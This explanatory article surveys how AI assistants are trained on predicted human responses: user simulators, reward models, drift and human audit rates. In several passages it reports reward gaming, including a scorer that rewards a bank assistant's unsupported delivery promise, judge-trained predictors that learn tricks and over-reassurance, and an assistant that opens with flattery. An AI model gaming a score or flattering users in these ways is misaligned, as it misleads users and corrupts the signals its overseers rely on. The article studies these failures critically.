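# Human oversight of AI systems trained on predicted human responses

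## What these training loops are and where people remain in them

An AI assistant is a language model that a developer has trained to answer people. Training requires a signal of which answers were good, and for several years this usually came from people who read answers and rated or ranked them. In a growing number of systems, the signal comes from a second model that predicts how a person would have responded. Software turns that prediction into a score, which is used in the assistant's next round of training. Nobody reads the ordinary exchange, so human oversight consists of the tasks people still do, from choosing the data and scoring rules to checking a sample of exchanges and halting the training when the checks find problems.

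The user predictor is the model that predicts human responses (many papers call it a user simulator), and the scorer is whatever assigns a number to an exchange.

### One cycle of the loop

Suppose a bank's support assistant handles 1,000,000 exchanges a week, each made up of a customer's message and the assistant's reply. Human reviewers read and score 2,000 of these, chosen at random, and models score the other 998,000. The audit rate, which is the share of exchanges that people review, is therefore 0.2%.

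A customer writes that a new card has not arrived after two weeks. The assistant generates four replies, but the customer sees only one. In the first, the assistant reports that the courier has no record of delivery and offers to issue another card. In the second, it apologises warmly and promises the card for tomorrow, although nothing in the bank's records supports this. The other two are vague. The user predictor then writes what the customer would probably say next to each reply. It predicts a question about how long another card will take after the accurate reply, and an enthusiastic thank-you after the promise. The scorer gives the promise 5 out of 5, the accurate reply 3 and the vague ones 2 each.

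The average of the four is 3. The training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that replies above the average become more probable and replies below it less probable. The false promise gains the most and the accurate reply gains nothing. Then the cycle starts again with the slightly changed assistant. A reviewer who could see the courier's record would have given the promise a 1, but the odds are 500 to 1 against any reviewer seeing this exchange. Reviewers can still notice false promises if they become a habit. If they spread to 1% of all exchanges, about 20 of the week's 2,000 reviewed exchanges would contain one.

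Predicting responses is useful even when there is a real customer, because the customer saw only one of the four replies and real users seldom give a verdict even on what they see. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Gemini model labelled 14.15% of users' reactions in a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations as criticism and 1.26% as praise. The rest were neutral, such as follow-up questions or changes of subject.

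### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and RLHF

The update at the end of the cycle is a kind of fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned general language from a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers and becomes more likely to produce answers like them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good examples are expensive to write. For qualities such as tone or politeness, there is also often no single correct answer.

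In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer instead of learning from an example answer. The answer receives a number, called the reward, and training shifts the model towards answers with higher rewards. For an assistant, the aim is to maximise the average of r(x, y), where x is a prompt, y is the assistant's answer and r is the reward. The procedure is the same whether r comes from a person, a formula or another model, so a prediction of the person's response can replace the person without changing the rest of the training.

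Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the reward, r, from human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to some 13,000 prompts. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to raise the assistant's score from the reward model, with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned starting point.

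Nobody rated any answers in that last step. It ran for 256,000 episodes, each a single prompt and answer, in batches of 512. That makes 500 rounds of generating answers, scoring them and updating the model, using only the reward model's scores. In 69.6% of comparisons, reward models of this kind picked the answer preferred by contractors whose ratings were not in their training data. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so by that measure a reward model predicted a contractor's preference nearly as well as another contractor did. However, most of the ranked answers came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the 69.6% figure is weaker evidence of how well reward models judged the answers that reinforcement learning went on to favour.

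Ordinary RLHF already trains mostly on predicted feedback (a model's estimate of the rating a person would have given). In newer loops, a model also predicts the user's next message, and often the whole conversation.

### Degrees of removal

At one end, a person scores every exchange from which the assistant learns. Researchers have trained robots and simple game-playing agents this way, with learning only while a human trainer gave feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged the approach infeasible for tasks that take thousands of hours of practice. If a reviewer needs three minutes per exchange, scoring the bank's million exchanges a week would take 50,000 hours, or 1,250 people working full time. Scoring the 2,000 sampled exchanges would take 100 hours.

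A middle option is to have people score only a sample of the agent's behavior, as Christiano and colleagues did. People saw less than 1% of what their agent did. They watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. A model learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward for everything else.

Their choices kept arriving while the agent learned, which mattered. In one test, with a program standing in for the human judges, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward predictor's training data covered only the situations that an unskilled player gets into. A sample of the assistant's current behaviour is therefore more useful than an equally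 large one from before training began, and the bank's 2,000 weekly human scores are for current behaviour. Those scores can be used only to measure the loop, or they can also feed back into it. Counterfactual oversight, for instance, has the assistant act on predicted feedback while consulting a real person on a small random share of decisions.

In the most automated loops, people only set up the training. They choose the conversation logs, write the scoring instructions, select the models and start the run. In the system that Naous and colleagues built, one model writes the simulated user's next message together with a private rating from 1 to 5, and the average rating over the conversation is the assistant's reward. Training raised the share of requirements that a small assistant met in a benchmark of real users' tasks from 28.78% to 41.44%, as judged by a Gemini model. On 909 conversations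 rated by people, the correlation between the simulator's ratings and theirs was 0.38. This was higher than for a same-sized model prompted to role-play a user, but still weak.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) separated the predictor from the scorer in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Their simulated user talks with the assistant for up to five turns, two other models each score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the assistant trains on the average score. The human contribution to such systems can be very large even when people made all of it before the training began. For example, the user simulators in *MIMESIS* (2026) start from 21.2 million training examples in 62 collections of text.

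Working deployments mix these arrangements. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that answers real customers' questions about a referral programme. Models computed its reward during training, partly by checking its claims against the company's records. Professional assessors did not score individual training exchanges, but they reviewed 674 of the agent's answers, and the developers turned the errors they found into yes-or-no checks, ten of which went into the reward. Assessors then examined samples of live conversations. In one set of 722 segments, they found critical errors in 0.7% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%), below the developers' deployment limit of 5%. Assessors still monitor the agent in service. People do not do the routine scoring, but their judgement enters before, during and after it, which probably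 makes this the closest published case to the imaginary bank.

### Why developers take people out

Cost is the most obvious reason to use model scores in place of human ones. In *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that a preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. At those prices, scoring all of the bank's exchanges would cost at least $1 million a week with humans and less than $10,000 with a model. The gap mattered much less in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues put the human labour for a typical Atari experiment at about $36 and the computing at about $25, and saw little to gain from cutting the labour further. Lambert notes that the price of human work has since stayed roughly flat while the price of model output has kept falling.

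Delay also matters. Reinforcement learning can require many trial interactions, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that each one with a real user takes up that person's time. Some evidence on speed comes from Nubank, a digital bank that uses simulated customers to screen new versions of its support agent, though not to train it. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten versions of an earlier agent took 212 days (21.2 days each), while five versions of its successor, developed with simulation, took 22 days (4.4 each). The two agents differed in other ways, so simulation may not explain the whole difference, but a batch of 100 simulated conversations finished in under ten minutes on average.

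Simulation also protects customers from the mistakes of a half-trained assistant. Alcobaça and colleagues worry that live experiments "expose customers to failures that can erode trust", and Suh and colleagues cite sparing real people from an undertrained model as an advantage of simulation. This is a reasonable argument for removing people from early training, but it is much weaker once the assistant is in service, because customers then encounter its mistakes whether or not a reviewer is checking its work.

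These savings come with a different kind of error. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the field that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while model feedback is biased but has little noise. Tired reviewers' slips tend to cancel out over thousands of scores. But if the scorer makes the same mistake every time, such as rewarding warm promises, it pushes the assistant in the same direction at every update.

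### Drift

Drift is the gap that opens between the loop's behaviour and the behaviour that direct human scoring would have produced. To make this exact, draw real exchanges at random, and let H(x, y) be the score that a competent human reviewer would give to reply y in situation x. Then

drift = average of H(x, y_direct) − average of H(x, y_loop)

where y_loop is the reply of the assistant that the loop trained, and y_direct is the reply the same assistant would have given if people had scored all of its training exchanges. If reviewers would accept 90% of the directly supervised assistant's replies and 86% of the loop's, drift is 4 percentage points, or 40,000 of the bank's exchanges every week. The same formula covers a particular behaviour. Let H be 1 when a reply contains a false promise and 0 otherwise, and the difference shows how much more or less often the loop's assistant makes one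 (here a negative result means more often).

The definition relies on human judgement because the scorer's ratings can rise when people's do not. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant against a model prompted to play the user. When the assistant talked with that simulated user, its score from the judge models rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. In a study of writing tasks with 283 participants, people preferred it to the untrained version 50.6% of the time, which is close to chance. The exchanges must be real, because simulated customers may not behave like actual ones, and chosen at random, because the conversations that draw complaints are not typical.

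The formula's term for the directly supervised assistant is nearly always missing, because no bank will pay to train that assistant just for comparison. Reviewers can instead compare the loop's assistant with an earlier version of itself, or the scorer's numbers with their own on the same exchanges. Neither comparison quite measures drift. For example, an assistant can improve on last month's version and still fall short of what direct supervision would have achieved.

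Drift has three sources. First, the user predictor can be wrong about how people behave. At Nubank, customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of real conversations, but simulated customers did so in only 22.4%. Second, the score can be wrong. Stoianov and colleagues rewarded a version of their agent for resembling human operators' standard answers. It did resemble them more closely, but a smaller share of its live conversations closed without a human operator stepping in (78.6% against 84.4%). Third, people can change while the predictor stays the same. The best simulator that Suh and colleagues used in training had learned from conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024, so it will keep imitating users from that period.

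## How a model predicts what a person will say

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. A user predictor does this for the user's side of a conversation, based on the messages so far and usually a short description of what the user wants. Developers mainly build these predictors by instructing a general model to play the user or by fine-tuning a model on messages that real users wrote.

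### Asking a general model to play the user

The quickest method is to write a prompt. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) did this for clothes shopping in *ConvApparel*. They gave a Gemini model the shopper's goal and the conversation so far, with advice such as "Real users are usually not verbose". In a second version, software also found the three most similar conversations in a collection of real ones and added them to the prompt as examples.

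Developers have usually trained the general model to be a helpful assistant, and this behavior is hard to suppress. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a model play a user who asks a multiple-choice question. The assistant replies that it does not know and asks the user for the answer, which someone who wanted to know would not have. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role in only 38.85% of 2,000 trials and tried to answer its own question in the rest. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in role 80.20% of the time, so a more capable assistant is not necessarily better at playing a user.

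### Turning a conversation around

Fine-tuning normally teaches a model to write the assistant's replies. Naous and colleagues instead trained a predictor, UserLM, to write the user's messages.

Suppose the bank has a recorded conversation in which a customer reports a missing card, the assistant offers a replacement, the customer asks how long it will take, the assistant answers, and the customer leaves. A model first summarises the customer's goal, perhaps as "get help with a card that has not arrived". The conversation then becomes three training examples. In the first, the predictor gets only the goal and learns to write the customer's opening message. In the second, it gets the goal, the opening message and the assistant's offer, and learns to write the question about timing. In the third, it gets the goal and all the messages, and learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation.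 A conversation with K user messages gives K + 1 examples.

The goal has to be vague, because the predictor can just copy a goal that contains every detail. Developers still need some goal to steer the predictor towards the tasks they want to test.

The researchers started with 384,336 English conversations between ChatGPT and its users. They kept each person's conversations together when dividing the data, so nobody appeared in both the training and test sets. The 343,951 training conversations produced 1,047,930 examples, or about three each, which means the average conversation had only two user messages. The predictor fitted real messages better when the researchers started from a base model, which has learned general language but has not been trained as an assistant.

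The larger version, UserLM-8b, stayed in role in 93.95% of the same trials, which GPT-4o often failed. It was also much better at ending conversations at the right point. It scored 63.54 on a 0-to-100 measure that penalises both missed and premature endings, while the prompted models scored between 1 and 16.

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o assist simulated users with mathematics and programming tasks. It succeeded in 74.6% of conversations when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and in 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They regard the lower figure as more realistic. That is plausible because real users are often vague, but UserLM-8b also added demands that were not in the original task far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%). The choice of predictor changed the assistant's success rate by about 17 percentage points, but no people attempted the same tasks, so the experiment does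 not show which result is closer to the truth.

### What a log-probability measures

One way to test a predictor is to show it a real conversation, stop before the user's next message, and look up the probability it gave to what the user actually wrote. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole message. These products become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead and divide by the number of tokens, N:

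mean log-probability = (1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token N)]

Each p is the probability of that token given everything before it. If a customer writes a three-token message and the predictor gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole message has a probability of 0.01. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.61, and dividing by the three tokens gives −1.54, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.22 per token. The figure can never exceed zero, and it is closer to zero when the predictor gives the tokens of the real message higher probabilities.

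Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to minus the mean log-probability. In this example the perplexity is 4.6, roughly as if the predictor had been choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens each time. UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.42 on conversations outside its training data, compared with 36.29 for an assistant model of the same size.

### Rewarding resemblance to the real reply

Log-probability can also serve as the training target. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compares this with training on a model's judgment of how closely a generated reply resembles the real one.

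The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general model, on DailyDialog, a collection of written dialogues about everyday life. They split its 11,118 training dialogues at every turn to get 76,052 examples. For each example, the model wrote 16 candidate replies, and another copy of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct judged them. The judge gave each candidate up to one point for having the same meaning as the real reply and up to one for containing the same information. In some runs, the model wrote out its reasoning before replying.

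The judge's scores rose steadily, but the model became worse at predicting people. Two annotators also compared generated replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate. The table gives the results, and its third column converts each log-probability into a typical probability per token. This conversion assumes that the published figures are per-token averages, as their size implies.

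| Training | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Typical probability per token | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 2.8% | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0.004% | 0% |
| Real replies | −1.72 | 18% | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 29% | 49.75% |

The judge-trained models wrote long, over-accommodating replies full of reassurance. They also learned tricks such as repeating recent lines or offering several alternative replies in parentheses. When the researchers blocked the simpler tricks, the models learned others. Reasoning made this worse, raising the judge's final score from about 1.4 to about 1.8 out of 2 while the log-probability fell sharply.

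Reasoning helped when the real reply was the target. In that version the model writes some reasoning, z, about the conversation, x, and its reward is the log-probability that it then gives to the real reply, y. The average of this reward is a lower bound on the quantity the researchers want to raise:

log p(y | x) ≥ average over z of log p(y | x, z)

Suppose two lines of reasoning are equally likely, and the real reply has a probability of 0.4 after one and 0.1 after the other. The reply's overall probability is 0.25, with a logarithm of −1.39. The average of the two logarithms is −1.61, which is lower, as the inequality requires. Training raises this average by making useful reasoning more common and improving the prediction that follows it.

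The log-probability column alone would be weak evidence, since two of the models trained on that measure. The human comparison is more independent, but it covered only 100 dialogues for each model. Chance could easily explain the gap between 47.25% and 49.75%, though not the gap between either figure and zero. The judge was also small, and the researchers found that the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. The experiment shows that a weak judge can ruin a predictor, but not whether a strong judge would.

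### Training a predictor to pass for human

Log-probability scores the predictor against only the message the customer wrote, even though the customer could reasonably have written many others. Another test is whether anyone can tell the predictor's messages from a person's.

Meshi and colleagues tried this with 4,146 shopping conversations from 897 paid participants. They trained a detector to separate these from conversations with three simulated shoppers: the two prompted versions and one they had fine-tuned on the real conversations. The detector was right 99% of the time and gave the simulated conversations an average 0.4% probability of being human. Even a simple program that counted words and word pairs was right 92% of the time.

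However, a detector trained on one kind of simulation can miss another. One trained on the simply prompted shopper recognised only 4.1% of the fine-tuned shopper's conversations as simulated. The clues a detector uses may also not matter for training an assistant, since a predictor whose grammar is too good could still produce complaints at the right moments.

For that reason, another part of the experiment is more informative. Participants had talked to either a helpful shopping assistant or one that the researchers had deliberately made confusing and unhelpful. The researchers built predictors using only conversations with the helpful assistant, then tested them with the unhelpful one. The fine-tuned predictor and the one with real examples in its prompt both showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. Meshi and Goldman note in *ConvApparel* (2026), a shorter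 account of the work, that the predictor with a simple prompt stayed polite and patient. A predictor in a training loop needs to predict how people will react to assistants unlike those in its data, because the assistant keeps changing.

Developers can also use the detector to improve the predictor. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, did so with real conversations from Ash, a mental health support chatbot. They fine-tuned a predictor on up to 160,000 sessions and trained a detector to estimate, after each user message, the probability p that the session was real. A message's reward is the change it makes in the log-odds:

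reward = log[p_after / (1 − p_after)] − log[p_before / (1 − p_before)]

A message that moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 earns a reward of 1.39. For each of the messages with the highest and lowest rewards, the predictor wrote eight alternatives, and the researchers trained it to prefer the more convincing ones. They did this three times, using a new detector each time so that the predictor could not keep exploiting an earlier detector's mistakes.

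Detectors facing the refined predictors were right about 53% of the time after the first user message and 87% to 90% of the time by the 25th, so Zhu and colleagues' description of the detector's final accuracy as near random is true only early in a conversation. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between fault rates with simulated users and with real ones rose from 0.53 before this training to 0.82 after two rounds of it. This result is more practical, because a predictor with that correlation could help developers choose which version to release. But 14 versions is a small sample, GPT-5 identified the faults, and no person judged whether the simulated users were realistic.

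Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a large general model as the judge instead of training a detector. It sees some of a user's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one real and one generated, and rates from 1 to 7 how likely the generated one is to be the human's. The reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

where s is the rating. A rating of 4, meaning that the judge cannot decide, earns 0.5, and ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Without the cap, the predictor learned to write messages that the judge found more human than real ones.

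People then took the same test, making 600 choices for each version of the predictor on each kind of text. In chat conversations, they picked the generated message over the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a predictor with fine-tuning alone. On Reddit comments, the figures were 50% and 41%. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the 57% suggests that the predictor had learned what readers expect a person to sound like, which is slightly different from what people write.

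These results show that training on a judge's score does not always ruin a predictor. Wang and colleagues rewarded one version for resembling the real message, much as Gandhi and colleagues had done, and even that version reached 50% on chat. But Wang and colleagues used a far larger judge, fine-tuned on real messages first, and penalised replies of the wrong length. They also report that their reward beat log-probability according to a model judge, but they had left out the part of Gandhi and colleagues' method that trains directly on the real reply, so the comparison does not show which target is better.

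### People and predictors on the same tasks

The studies so far mostly compare messages. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared whole conversations by giving people and predictors the same tasks and the same assistant. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service assistants. Each participant received an instruction, such as to return an air purifier, and dealt with a GPT-5.2 assistant that could look up and change orders. Three separate groups covered all the tasks. The same customers were also played by 31 models.

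The researchers combined the differences into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. Four concern behaviour: style, how users give information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. For each habit that they counted, with M as the model's rate and H as the human rate,

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, for a similarity score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7. The fifth score measures how closely the assistant's success rate with the predictor matches its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the predictor's ratings of the assistant match people's ratings.

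When the researchers compared the groups of people with one another, the index was 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling for the predictors. The best predictor, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It came fairly close to people in its reactions to errors (87.6 against 93.5) but not in style (45.1 against 87.4). UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below the prompted GPT-4o at 71.2, although it had clearly beaten prompted GPT-4o in its own creators' tests. Zhou and colleagues think the specialised predictors had trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b had learned to write like a ChatGPT user, which evidently did not prepare it to play an airline passenger with a booking reference and a list of conditions.

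Most of the general models were too cooperative. They volunteered details early and politely tried something else when the assistant made a mistake, whereas people became curt or accused it of being useless. In the air purifier task, the human customer gave only a name and postcode when asked for identification, and later said "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. That conversation took eight customer messages, while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, needed three. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The difference between an assistant's performance with simulated users and with real ones is called the sim-to-real gap, and here it reached 14 points.

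Models also rated the experience of talking to the assistant more generously than people did. When GPT-5.1 and the participants filled in the same survey about the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale and its overall performance higher by 18%. It gave slightly lower ratings than people did for whether the assistant had completed the task.

Part of the problem may be that nobody can reliably judge satisfaction from a transcript. In the clothes-shopping study, participants rated their own satisfaction after each conversation. A model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with theirs, and human outsiders' ratings had a correlation of 0.16. The model's and outsiders' ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with each other. A predictor can therefore match what observers think a customer felt and still be wrong about what the customer did feel.

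Better instructions did not fix the behaviour. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% found in people's messages. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

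The exact figures depend on the study's design. The participants played assigned roles, nearly all of them spoke English as their main language, and they dealt with only one assistant. The behavioural scores come largely from matching words and phrases, and the error-reaction score counts these in every message, even when the assistant has not just made an error. But the gap between 76.0 and 92.7 is large compared with the variation of about one point between groups of people.

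### One average person is not a population

If 60% of the bank's customers respond to news of a delay with a question, 30% with a complaint and 10% by leaving, a predictor that always writes a question will be right more often than one that always gives either of the other responses. But an assistant that talks only to the first predictor will never receive a complaint. Averages can mislead in the same way. If half the customers write 5 words and half write 45, a predictor that always writes 25 words matches the average length but not the length of any customer's message.

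To measure this, researchers need to compare how often each kind of behaviour occurs. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, had a model describe how users behaved in 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations, and in simulated versions of them. Software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. If P(c) is the share of real users in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, then

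KL(P‖Q) = sum over c of P(c) × log[P(c) / Q(c)]

is large when the predictor omits behaviour that is common among real users. Swapping P and Q gives a measure that is large when the predictor invents behaviour that real users rarely show. If the bank's predictor produces 90% questions, 9% complaints and 1% departures, the first measure is 0.35, and it would be zero if the shares were correct.

A third measure, which combines both kinds of error, was 0.028 on coding when the researchers compared two sets of real users. The best of 24 predictors, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246, nearly nine times as much. Most of the predictors behaved alike, although mixing two that behaved differently brought the result closer to real users. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) reports that simulated programmers given ready-made descriptions of invented characters still fell into similar patterns, while descriptions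 assembled from the traits of real users considerably narrowed the gap between simulated and real users.

Even a predictor with the right mix of behaviours can assign them to the wrong people. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, some of whom went on to pay. Chen had a model write the customer's next message at a certain point in each conversation and compared it with the real one. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy), the model overstated the interest of eventual buyers by only 0.09 but that of non-buyers by 0.40. When Chen told the model that it could lose interest, the average error fell to about a fifth of its original size. The difference between the groups barely changed, because the model now made the buyers too reluctant, so a developer who looked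 only at the average would have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved.

Predictions can also be less accurate for some populations than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

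When a predictor is used for training, its most important property is that it reacts to what the assistant does. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real conversations in which an assistant either challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A GPT-based predictor objected after 27.1% of each. This was too often overall, but lowering the rate would not have helped, because the assistant's stance did not affect how often the predictor objected. It objected mainly when the assistant's position was wrong, and sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Two Claude models reacted to stance about as much as people did, although they objected too often. Models did all the labelling, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

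Models often judge fidelity too, and they are better at spotting large differences than small ones. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compared a model's scores with the researchers' own choices of which of two simulated users was closer to the real one. The researchers agreed with the model 80.5% of the time when its scores differed by one point and 97.4% of the time when they differed by at least three.

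A good score is reassuring only if a bad predictor would score worse. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this by planting ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal or stopping too soon. Of the four published sets of fidelity measures they applied, three detected five or six of the faults each, and the set adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. All four missed a simulated user that favoured one assistant and excused its errors, even though this changed how the assistants ranked. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but they had been designed with such faults in mind and might miss other kinds.

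## How a predicted response becomes a score

A predicted reply is text, but the training algorithm needs a numerical score for each of the assistant's answers. Developers can produce this score by training a model to predict people's preferences without generating a reply, by computing the probability of a favourable reply, or by letting a simulated conversation continue and grading it. The choice matters because the assistant cannot learn from anything the score leaves out.

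### Predicting a preference

The reward model in ordinary RLHF learns from people's choices between answers to the same prompt. As Liu and colleagues describe, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that produces token probabilities with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

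P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 reviewers prefer the bank's accurate reply to a vague one, the best fit is a gap of about 1 point.

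The prediction depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. A score of 4 means only that an answer should usually beat one with a score of 3, and doesn't show that the answer is acceptable. Each comparison is also between answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons give little basis for comparing scores across different customers' questions.

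The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, not the courier's record or anything that happened afterwards. It also inherits the limits of the people who made the comparisons. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asked who the president of South Africa was and preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. That person may have known the answer or liked the more careful wording. The data contain only the choice, so a reward model can fit it equally well by learning to favour either correct facts or careful wording.

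### Comparing the odds of praise and complaint

*Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) describes a method that needs no preference data. A helpful answer should make praise more likely as the user's next message and complaint less likely. The researchers wrote 60 short replies: ten favourable and ten unfavourable ones for each of three qualities, which were understanding, engagingness and following instructions. "That makes perfect sense!" is one of the favourable replies, and "That makes no sense!" is one of the unfavourable ones. A language model then computes how probable each reply would be after a given answer, without generating any text. For each quality,

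score = average log p(favourable replies) − average log p(unfavourable replies)

and the final score is the average over the three qualities. Here log p is the total for the whole reply, not the per-token average, so long replies weigh more. But every answer faces the same list.

Suppose the favourable replies have an average log-probability of −12 after response A and the unfavourable ones −15. A's score is the difference, −12 − (−15) = 3. After response B the averages are −11 and −13, so B scores 2. A scores higher even though praise is about 2.7 times (e¹) as likely after B, because complaints are about 7.4 times (e²) as likely after B. B may draw more comments of any kind, and the subtraction removes much of that effect. In the researchers' tests, the higher-scoring answer matched the recorded preference between two answers 66.4% of the time when the score used both lists, 54.7% with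 only the favourable replies and 57.5% with only the unfavourable ones. Guessing would give 50%.

Any chat model whose probabilities are available can produce this score, including the assistant's own base model. In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small general model, scored its own answers. The table compares it with other scorers on eight sets of paired answers and four sets of rated answers. ArmoRM is a reward model trained on about a million comparisons. Its first number in the table excludes one of the eight sets because that set was in its training data.

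| Scorer | Agreement with preferred answer | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, probability of the answer itself | 56.3% | 0.106 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge | 65.7% | 0.126 |
| Follow-up likelihood | 66.4% | 0.433 |
| Follow-up likelihood after extra training | 71.0% | 0.577 |
| ArmoRM | 76.3% | 0.496 |

This is a good result for a method with no preference labels, though the best reward model was still clearly better at choosing between two answers. The extra training used 100,000 pieces of written feedback from an existing collection. Third-party evaluators produced the feedback, and GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded it as first-person remarks. The improved scorer therefore predicts something closer to an evaluator's comment in a user's voice than to what a user would type.

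The number of replies may matter less than it seems. Scores based on a single complaint, "What are you trying to say?", favored the preferred answer 66.6% of the time, about as often as scores based on all 60 replies. The researchers found this complaint by testing each reply separately on the same benchmarks, so luck probably helped, and the full list did better on the ratings. Still, a good part of the signal may come from whether an answer is easy to follow, which is different from whether it is true.

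To train an assistant with these scores, the researchers had it write several answers to each of 100,000 prompts and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring answer to each. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more probable relative to the other without a separate reward model. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model to compare an assistant's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4, and corrects the result for length. On this benchmark, Llama's win rate rose from 28.72% to 33.17%, compared with 41.40% when the same training used ArmoRM's scores. Another small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, also scored its own answers, but its win rate fell from 29.74% to 28.78%. It rose only when the scores came from the version of Llama with the extra training.

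A second benchmark gives some idea of what Llama learned. GPT-4 was again the judge, and on a five-point scale Llama's factual accuracy barely changed (3.55 to 3.57), while its insightfulness rose from 3.08 to 3.24 and its conciseness fell from 3.69 to 3.23. In one published example, the trained model begins its answer about the names of US states with "What a great question!" One example doesn't show that the model does this regularly, but a compliment is an easy way to make a friendly reply more likely.

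Real users seldom write anything like the favourable replies on the 2024 list, and later work has moved from invented replies towards real ones. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on 186,000 real exchanges, each with a label from 1 (the user rejects the answer) to 4 (the user is openly satisfied). Its score is the expected label:

score = 1 + P(label above 1) + P(label above 2) + P(label above 3)

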